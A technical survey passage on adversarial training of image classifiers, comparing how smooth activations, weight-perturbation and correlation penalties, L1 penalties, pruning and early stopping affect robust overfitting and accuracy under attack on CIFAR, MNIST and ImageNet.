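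t = (g/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

With c = g = 1, this length is close to 1 when ν is near zero, but only 0.5 when ν = 4. Singla and colleagues offer the argument as intuition, not proof, because it holds the gradient and the margin fixed, whereas a new activation changes both. In their trained networks, the largest curvature with respect to the input was higher for activations that bend more sharply.

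The networks are ResNet-18s trained with ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255 and tested with 20 steps and five restarts. "Best" is the test accuracy of the checkpoint that scored highest on held-out images. LiSHT is x·tanh(x), and Mish is another smooth relative of ReLU. The curvature column gives each activation's second derivative at zero, calculated from its formula.

| Data | Activation | Curvature at zero | Training accuracy under attack (%) | Test accuracy under attack, final (%) | Test accuracy under attack, best (%) |
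|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LiSHT | 2.0 | 92.3 | 47.2 | 50.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | kink | 82.5 | 49.3 | 51.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | GELU | 0.8 | 65.5 | 49.3 | 50.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mish | 0.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 49.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | SiLU | 0.5 | 56.2 | 48.9 | 49.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ReLU | kink | 79.9 | 18.8 | 25.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | GELU | 0.8 | 58.0 | 21.6 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SiLU | 0.5 | 37.8 | 24.3 | 25.8 |

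On CIFAR-10, replacing ReLU with SiLU reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 33 points to 7, but only by lowering training accuracy. SiLU's final test accuracy was slightly below ReLU's, and its best was 1.7 points below ReLU's best. On CIFAR-100, SiLU's final robust accuracy was 5.5 points above ReLU's because SiLU avoided robust overfitting, but stopping the ReLU network early achieved the same robustness. Early stopping reduced the ReLU network's clean accuracy only slightly, from 51.6% to 51.1%.

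These results suggest that regularisation is the main effect on small data sets, and show that smoothness is neither sufficient nor necessary for it. LiSHT overfitted more than ReLU even though it is smooth. Singla and colleagues found no robust overfitting with LeakyReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs and a kink at zero, when its two slopes were close enough. LiSHT looks like a rounded |x|, so its slope changes by about 2 across zero, compared with 1 for ReLU. The total change in slope may therefore matter more than whether the change is gradual.

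On ImageNet, by contrast, smoother weight updates lowered the training loss. The evidence suggests that the two data sets behave differently, so weaker fitting alone probably does not explain most of SiLU's advantage on ImageNet. The CIFAR experiments also used a stronger training attack, which leaves less to gain from better attack gradients.

### Smoothness in the inputs and in the weights

*Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* shows that flattening the loss with respect to the input can make its gradient with respect to the weights change faster. A network that is smoother in its inputs therefore doesn't always have an adversarial loss that is smoother in its weights.

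For example, in a model with one weight w, let the loss after a perturbation z be wz − kz²/2, where k is its curvature in the input. The attacker's best choice is z = w/k, provided that this lies within the attack strength ε, and the adversarial loss is then w²/(2k), which has curvature 1/k in the weight. Reducing k from 10 to 0.1 therefore makes the adversarial loss a hundred times more curved in the weight, even though the original loss becomes a hundred times less curved in the input. As k approaches zero, the adversarial loss approaches ε|w|, which has a kink at w = 0.

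The smoothness of the adversarial loss also depends on which norm limits the attack. For linear classification, the worst L2 perturbation points along the weight vector, so it changes gradually with the weights, at a rate of at most ε divided by the length of the shortest weight vector considered. The worst L∞ perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights, so when a weight crosses zero, the perturbation of the corresponding input feature jumps by 2ε. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* extends this comparison to deep networks. If the worst perturbation lies strictly inside the permitted region, the adversarial loss is locally smooth for both attacks. If it lies on the boundary, the L2 loss can still be locally smooth, but the L∞ loss may not be.

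If kinks caused robust overfitting, L∞ training should overfit more than L2 training. Rice's team found this on the three smaller data sets, but on ImageNet L2 training overfit more. The L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 were also much smaller in L2 length than the L∞ attacks could be, so the difference in attack size could explain even the results that fit the prediction.

The same paper smooths the loss directly with EntropySGD, an existing optimiser. EntropySGD replaces the loss L at weights θ with

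−log ∫ exp(−L(θ′) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖²) dθ′

This works like the Moreau envelope, except that it averages over nearby weights, giving more influence to those with low loss, instead of selecting the single best point. The paper proves that the new objective is smooth even if L has kinks, and reports that the method made adversarial training faster and the networks more robust. Averaging nearby weights also favours flat regions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from removing kinks.

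### Flat minima and weight perturbation

Wu and colleagues introduced adversarial weight perturbation in 2020 to flatten the loss as a function of the weights. At each step, the method computes attacked images as usual, then changes the weights within a small limit to increase the loss on those images further. It takes the gradient at the changed weights and uses it to update the original ones. This trains the network to keep its loss low across a neighbourhood of its weights.

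Weight perturbation can make the training objective less smooth. Take the smooth function 1000w² from the introduction. If the perturbation can be as large as 0.1, the objective becomes 1000(|w| + 0.1)², whose slope jumps from −200 to 200 at zero. So the success of weight perturbation is evidence that flatness helps robustness, not that smoothness does.

The method raises robustness against AutoAttack, a strong attack. Jin and colleagues added it to TRADES, which early-stopped PGD training had matched, and tested it at ε = 8/255. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 48.6% to 51.7% for ResNet-18 and from 52.7% to 56.2% for a wide 34-layer network. On CIFAR-100, the wide network improved from 26.9% to 28.5%. Clean accuracy changed by at most about one point in each case.

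Other work that Singla and colleagues cite reduced robust overfitting by combining weight averaging with knowledge distillation, which trains a network on another network's predicted probabilities instead of hard labels. This smooths both the path the weights take during training and the training targets.

### Reducing correlations between weights

S2O was introduced in a 2022 conference paper, and Jin and colleagues extended it in 2026. It starts from the PAC-Bayesian bound discussed earlier, which adds independent noise to every weight. Jin and colleagues allow the noise to be correlated across weights, and their version of the bound suggests keeping the correlations weak.

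Estimating the correlations between all weights would take far too much memory, so the method uses an approximation:

1. Near a minimum, treat the weights as Gaussian, with the inverse of the loss's curvature matrix as their covariance.
2. For a single layer, approximate this inverse by a product of two smaller matrices. One is the inverse covariance of the activations entering the layer.
3. Rescale that matrix so that its diagonal entries equal 1, and add the sum of its squared entries to the training loss, once for clean images and once for attacked ones.

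For example, the added term is 3.28 for two activations with correlation 0.8, and 2 if they are uncorrelated. The experiments apply the penalty only to the last layer, which adds about 20% to training time. The penalty does not smooth the attack or the activation functions.

The next table shows how the strength of the penalty affected ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The gap is the difference between training and test accuracy against 20 steps of PGD.

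| Penalty weight | Clean accuracy (%) | Test accuracy, PGD (%) | Test accuracy, AutoAttack (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4 | 52.8 | 47.1 | 9.6 |
| 0.05 | 83.2 | 53.8 | 48.5 | 8.2 |
| 0.1 | 83.7 | 55.1 | 48.3 | 6.4 |
| 0.2 | 83.4 | 54.6 | 47.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.3 | 82.9 | 54.2 | 46.5 | 5.1 |

At a weight of 0.1, the penalty improves robustness by 2.3 points against PGD but only 1.2 against AutoAttack. At 0.3, the gap is nearly half its original size, and the network still does better than the baseline against PGD but worse against AutoAttack. The gap and the PGD result alone would not reveal this decline.

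Other tests gave mostly small improvements. Against AutoAttack, S2O raised the accuracy of a vision transformer, ViT-B, from 48.3% to 49.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.2% to 66.4% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. When added to TRADES with weight perturbation, it raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.7 points but lowered the wide network's by 0.3 points. The tables don't show how much results vary between runs, so differences of this size are uncertain.

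### Compared with more data and larger networks

On ImageNet, changing the activation function required no extra computation and often improved robustness more than enlarging the network. This table compares ReLU and SiLU in networks of several sizes, using PGD results from Xie and colleagues.

| Network | ReLU (%) | SiLU (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 33.0 | 42.3 | 9.3 |
| Three times deeper | 39.4 | 46.0 | 6.6 |
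| Four times wider | 36.7 | 45.1 | 8.4 |
| Higher image resolution | 36.9 | 44.1 | 7.2 |
| All three changes | 46.3 | 51.2 | 4.9 |

A ResNet-50 with SiLU was more robust than a ReLU network three times as deep. But SiLU's advantage over ReLU was only about half as large in the largest network, and scaling up a SiLU network still raised robustness by 8.9 points. EfficientNet-L1, a larger architecture trained for longer with several other improvements, reached 58.6% with SiLU. All these networks were trained on single-step attacks, so the gains may be smaller with a stronger training attack.

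On CIFAR-10, more data has had a larger effect than smoothing. In the Moreau envelope experiments, extra images raised accuracy against AutoAttack by about 7.5 points. Weight perturbation adds about 3 points, and moving from ResNet-18 to the wide 34-layer network adds about 4 when both networks are trained with TRADES.

Published results for other methods, which Jin and colleagues collected in 2026, show a similar order. The best network in their comparison without extra data is a very large 70-layer network, which reaches 57.2%. Smaller 28-layer networks reach 60.7% and 61.0% after training on a million images from a generative model. These networks differ in more than their data, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the extra images.

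Fine-tuning the 61.0% network with S2O raised it to 61.4%. S2O also added 0.2 points on CIFAR-100, to reach 31.2%, and 0.3 points on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs, to reach 31.6%. Without the generated images, the same penalty had added 0.9 to 1.4 points to TRADES on CIFAR-10. Such regularisation therefore seems to help partly by substituting for data.

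## Do L1 penalties make deep networks more robust?

In a linear model, setting an input's weight to zero stops an attacker from using that input to change the output. A deep network has many weights for every input, so the link between small weights and robustness is weaker. Xing and colleagues found that an L1 penalty raised accuracy under attack on two image datasets. Rice and colleagues found in a separate test that early stopping worked better than the penalty.

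### Few training images

The first experiment stays close to the high-dimensional theory. Xing and colleagues trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using small random samples of 784-pixel MNIST images. The L2 attack had strength 3, enough to turn nine pixels from black to white. They trained for 2,000 epochs with λ = 0 or λ = 0.001, and repeated the experiment 30 times.

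The networks classified every training image correctly, even under attack, with or without the penalty. On test images, the penalised networks were clearly more accurate under attack. Clean test accuracy quickly approached 99% for both as the sample grew. The penalty also helped under L∞ attacks of strength 0.3, and it helped whether training used the exact attack or the surrogate. Testing always used the exact attack, so a weaker test attack does not explain the advantage.

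This resembles the linear case, where a model trained on few examples fits its training set perfectly and generalises badly. Images of zeros and ones also suit a sparse model, since pixels near the border are black in almost every image and carry almost no information. But a squared penalty would shrink the weights on those pixels too, and without comparing the two penalties we can't tell whether the L1 form matters.

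### The full CIFAR-10 training set

The second experiment used all the CIFAR-10 training images and WideResNet34-10, a wide 34-layer network with about 46 million weights.

| Attack | λ | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.5 | 0 | 84.35 | 61.76 |
| L2, 0.5 | 10⁻⁵ | 86.57 | 63.07 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 0 | 82.87 | 50.34 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 10⁻⁵ | 84.80 | 54.26 |

The penalty improved all four figures. The reported spread is between 0.1 and 0.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

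Theorem 9 does not predict this result, because it assumes a linear model with uncorrelated inputs and is mainly useful when inputs outnumber examples. In CIFAR-10, the inputs are correlated and the examples outnumber them. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers a different setting. Although λ needs careful tuning in dense linear models, they chose it here by a rule of thumb, making the penalty about as large as the cross-entropy loss. If the penalty and the loss are both around 1, the average weight is only about 0.002 in size.

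Xing and colleagues do not report which attack they used for the CIFAR-10 tests. The choice of attack can affect measured robustness as much as the penalty does. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack often lowers a network's accuracy by three or four points, and a gain against PGD can shrink against AutoAttack, as it did for S2O.

They also do not say whether the baseline used weight decay, the squared penalty that is standard for image networks. Without weight decay, the experiment compares an L1 penalty with no penalty. With a typical weight decay, which adds 0.0005w to the gradient for a weight w, the L1 penalty pulls harder on every weight smaller than 0.02, and ten times as hard on a weight of size 0.002. The L1 penalty could therefore still be acting mainly as a stronger general penalty.

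The third missing detail is when training stopped. Without early stopping, the wide 28-layer network that Rice's team trained at ε = 8/255 peaked at 56.8% accuracy under attack and ended at 48.6%. Both L∞ figures in the table lie between those two values, so the baseline may have overfitted and the penalty may have restored some of the lost accuracy.

The L2 baseline looks weak as well. At almost the same attack strength, a much smaller network from Rice's team ended with 68.9%, about seven points above the unpenalised WideResNet and six above the penalised one. The two teams may have tested with different attacks, so this comparison is rough.

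### Early stopping does better

Rice and colleagues compared an L1 penalty with early stopping. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against L∞ attacks of size 8/255, using ten PGD steps, and tried four values of λ from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻³. The two smaller values left some robust overfitting, and the two larger ones reduced accuracy too much.

The best value was 5 × 10⁻⁵. The table shows accuracies, converted from the team's error rates. "Best" again means the highest test accuracy under attack at any point in the run.

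| Method | Under attack, end (%) | Under attack, best (%) | Clean, end (%) | Clean, at best point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.1 | 53.3 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| L1 penalty | 47.0 | 51.4 | 84.1 | 84.6 |

Even with the best stopping time, the penalised network was 1.9 points less accurate under attack than the unpenalised one, though 2.8 points more accurate on clean images. A squared penalty did slightly better than either, with 53.6% accuracy under attack at its best point.

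This is the better-controlled test of whether the L1 penalty improves robustness beyond early stopping alone, and the penalty gave no improvement. The test does not refute the CIFAR-10 result of Xing's team, who used a larger network and a λ of 10⁻⁵, which falls between two of the values in the sweep.

### What small weights mean in a deep network

In linear regression, the L1 norm of the weights determines exactly how much an L∞ attack of a given size can change the prediction. This relationship doesn't hold in deep networks, for several reasons.

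A normalisation step follows many layers of a WideResNet and rescales their outputs to a standard range. Dividing such a layer's weights by ten cuts their L1 norm by 90% and leaves the network's predictions unchanged, with or without an attack. But it also makes the gradient ten times as large, so each training step moves the weights ten times as far, or 100 times as far relative to their new size.

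An L1 penalty may therefore act partly like a larger step size. Rice and colleagues found that raising the initial step size from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the best accuracy under attack from 53.3% to 51.3%. The L1 penalty caused a similar drop, though the match may be a coincidence.

Ordinary SGD also rarely makes a weight exactly zero. With λ = 10⁻⁵ and a step size of 0.1, the penalty moves each weight toward zero by a millionth per step, so a weight already closer than that overshoots. Lasso solvers avoid this by setting a weight to zero when a step would carry it past zero. Xing and colleagues do not report how many weights ended near zero, so their gain could come from smaller weights rather than fewer weights.

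A network with very few non-zero weights can still depend on most of its inputs. Suppose each unit connects to only ten units in the layer below. The first layer then lacks more than 99.6% of the possible connections to a CIFAR-10 image, but a unit in the third layer can depend on 1,000 colour values, and a unit in the fourth on all 3,072.

### Pruning without adversarial training

Pruning makes a network sparse directly, by deleting weights. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) note in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* that two early studies from the same year, one by Wang, Ding and colleagues and one by Ye, Wang and colleagues, reached opposite conclusions about how pruning affects robustness.

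Guo and colleagues trained models on clean images, repeatedly deleted the smallest third of the remaining weights, and retrained after each round. For linear classifiers on handwritten digits, pruning raised accuracy under L∞ attacks but did not help against L2 attacks. For a classifier of ones and sevens, the first round of pruning reduced the average L2 distance to a misclassified image from 2.010 to 2.001. These results fit the dual-norm formula. The distance to a linear boundary is |θᵀx|/‖θ‖₁ for L∞ attacks and |θᵀx|/‖θ‖₂ for L2 attacks, so only the L∞ distance favours sparse weights.

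By contrast, moderate pruning made nonlinear networks more robust to both kinds of attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but heavy pruning made them less robust. Robustness rose and fell in the same way when the team put an L1 penalty on the outputs of the hidden units instead of deleting weights. The table gives their results for two small MNIST networks. The L2 column is the average distance an attack needed to change a correct prediction.

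| Network | Inactive units before the last layer (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under L∞ attack (%) | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 45 | 98.2 | 28.6 | 1.32 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 76 | 98.3 | 39.9 | 1.59 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 95 | 98.0 | 21.0 | 1.14 |
| LeNet-5 | 51 | 99.1 | 73.9 | 2.78 |
| LeNet-5 | 98 | 99.2 | 77.3 | 3.17 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 67.4 | 2.08 |

Clean accuracy barely changes in the table, so it does not reveal the loss of robustness. The team also tested heavily compressed networks from an earlier project by two of its members. A LeNet-5 with 99% of its weights removed had 67.9% accuracy under L∞ attack and an L2 distance of 1.74, compared with 78.9% and 2.72 for the dense version.

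The theory behind these experiments explains the rise better than the fall. A prediction is safe if the correct class leads every other class by more than the attack can erase. An attack can erase at most its strength times the rate at which the lead changes with the input. Guo and colleagues prove that deleting weights at random lowers an upper bound on that rate. But deleting weights can also reduce the lead, and in practice the method deletes the smallest weights, not random ones, and then retrains.

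The L∞ tests were weak by current standards, because the attacks took only a single gradient step, in one version after a random start. The results show that sparsity can make an undefended network somewhat harder to fool. None of the networks had adversarial training, so the results don't show that sparsity adds anything to a real defence.

### Sparse networks with adversarial training

Later work combined the two. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) pruned adversarially trained networks to make them small enough for devices with little memory or computing power. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsity Winning Twice*, tested whether sparsity during training reduces robust overfitting. They used L∞ attacks of size 8/255, with ten PGD steps for training and twenty for testing. They kept standard weight decay throughout.

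One of their methods, Robust Bird, selects the connections before adversarial training begins:

1. Train the network on clean images and, after each epoch, mark the smallest weights for deletion.
2. When the set of marked weights stops changing much from epoch to epoch, delete them.
3. Return the remaining weights to their initial values and train them adversarially.

Another method, Flying Bird+, starts with a random subset of the network's connections and changes them during adversarial training. Every 2,000 steps it deletes the smallest weights and restores missing ones with large gradients. It deletes more if the generalisation gap has been growing, and restores more if the loss on held-out images has stopped improving.

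The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The smaller dense networks have as many weights as the sparse ones but no missing connections. For Flying Bird+, the table lists the starting share of weights removed.

| Network | Weights removed (%) | Accuracy under PGD, best (%) | Accuracy under PGD, end (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 51.1 | 43.6 | 38.8 |
| Smaller dense | 80 | 49.0 | 44.2 | 21.7 |
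| Robust Bird | 80 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 23.4 |
| Flying Bird+ | 80 | 51.7 | 47.5 | 23.9 |
| Smaller dense | 90 | 46.8 | 45.5 | 13.9 |
| Robust Bird | 90 | 49.1 | 46.6 | 16.6 |
| Flying Bird+ | 90 | 50.9 | 49.3 | 15.2 |
| Smaller dense | 95 | 46.0 | 44.6 | 7.9 |
| Robust Bird | 95 | 47.5 | 46.5 | 9.2 |
| Flying Bird+ | 95 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 9.3 |

Sparsity shrinks the gap mostly by making the training images harder to fit. Training accuracy under attack (final test accuracy plus the gap) falls from 82% for the full network to 58% for Flying Bird+ at 95% sparsity, while final test accuracy rises by only 5 points. At each size, the smaller dense network has the smallest gap and the lowest peak accuracy.

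It does matter which connections remain. With 90% of the weights removed, Flying Bird+ peaked 4.1 points above a dense network of the same size. Robust Bird does not have to use adversarial training to choose its connections. On CIFAR-100, connections chosen by ordinary training did slightly better.

Early stopping removes most of the advantage over the full network, as it did for the L1 penalty. Only Flying Bird+ at 80% improved on the full network's best accuracy in the table, by 0.6 points, and that lead disappears against AutoAttack. With each network stopped at its best point on held-out images, the full network had 47.4% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and Flying Bird+ had 47.1%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 23.2% and 22.9%. At the end of training, the sparse networks were ahead by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on CIFAR-100.

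In some cases sparsity lowered robustness. When Chen and colleagues applied Robust Bird to VGG-16, an older architecture, and removed 80% of the weights, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 48.3% to 47.7% at the best point in training and from 42.7% to 41.7% at the end. Robust overfitting also became slightly worse.

The saving in computation is easier to establish. At 80% sparsity, training with Flying Bird+ took about 16% of the arithmetic operations needed to train the full network, and at 90% about 9%. A sparse network that only matches an early-stopped dense one is still useful if the dense one takes several times as much computation to run, although ordinary hardware does not always run sparse networks faster.

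More recent work on sparse networks tests against a wider range of attacks. For example, *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) uses TRADES for training and six attacks for testing, including AutoAttack and a version of Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Neither CIFAR-10 experiment with an L1 weight penalty reports results against AutoAttack.

### The L1 norm of the input gradient

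L∞ adversarial training does penalise an L1 norm in deep networks, but it is the norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input. Let g be that gradient at a training example x. The derivation takes three steps:

1. For a small perturbation z, the loss at x + z is approximately ℓ(x) + gᵀz.
2. An L∞ attacker can choose each coordinate of z separately. The best choice is +ε where the gradient is positive and −ε where it is negative, so coordinate j adds ε|gⱼ| to the loss.
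3. Adding up the coordinates gives an adversarial loss of approximately ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁.

Under an L2 attack, the best perturbation points along g and the extra term is ε‖g‖₂, which has no preference for sparse gradients.

For linear regression, g = −2rθ, where r is the residual, so the penalty is 2ε|r|‖θ‖₁. This is the middle term of the exact loss, which makes L∞ training resemble the lasso. The approximation leaves out the last term, ε²‖θ‖₁². In the introduction's example with weights (3, 4), a residual of 1 and ε = 0.1, the exact loss is 2.89 and the approximation gives 2.40. If the residual is zero, the exact loss is 0.49 but the approximation gives zero, so a gradient penalty does not protect a model that interpolates the training data.

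Classifiers have a similar problem with confident predictions. Suppose a linear classifier with the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−m)) has a margin m of 5 on an example, and an attack can lower the margin by 5, to the decision boundary. The true adversarial loss is 0.69, but the gradient formula gives 0.04 because the slope of the loss is almost zero at a margin of 5. A network can therefore reduce the gradient penalty by becoming more confident, without becoming harder to attack.

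Curvature adds another error. If the input gradient changes at a rate of at most β per unit of L2 distance, the approximation is off by at most β/2 times the squared L2 length of the perturbation. An L∞ attack of size 8/255 on all 3,072 colour values has a squared length of 3.02, so the error can reach 1.5β. At 2/255, it can reach only 0.09β. Cutting ε to a quarter reduces the penalty to a quarter but the possible error to a sixteenth. The approximation is reasonable for weak attacks but less reliable at the strength most experiments use, which is why adversarial training normally computes the attack with several PGD steps.

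Using the gradient's largest size anywhere within the attacker's reach, instead of its size at one point, avoids this error. Guo and colleagues use a guarantee that does this for the lead of the correct class. An L∞ attack cannot change the prediction if ε times the largest L1 norm of the lead's gradient is smaller than the lead. That maximum is hard to compute for a deep network.

Recent measurements agree with the first-order argument. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compares ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the same weight decay but different L∞ attack strengths. Training against stronger attacks produced sparser input gradients. Even a weak attack that hardly changed accuracy made the gradients sparser and greatly reduced their L1 norm.

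The paper also measures the Hoyer sparsity of the gradient g, which depends on the ratio ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂. It is 0 when all entries of g have the same size and 1 when only one entry is non-zero. Shrinking the whole gradient does not change this measure, so a rise means the gradient has become more concentrated. L∞ training raised Hoyer sparsity, while L2 training and weight decay did not.

A network with dense weights can still have sparse gradients. For example, one layer can rotate its input and a second can undo the rotation, so that together they pass a single input to the output even though both have dense weights. L∞ training can therefore make a network rely on fewer pixels without removing any connections. The 2026 experiments varied a squared weight penalty, so they do not show whether an L1 penalty on the weights would also concentrate the gradient.
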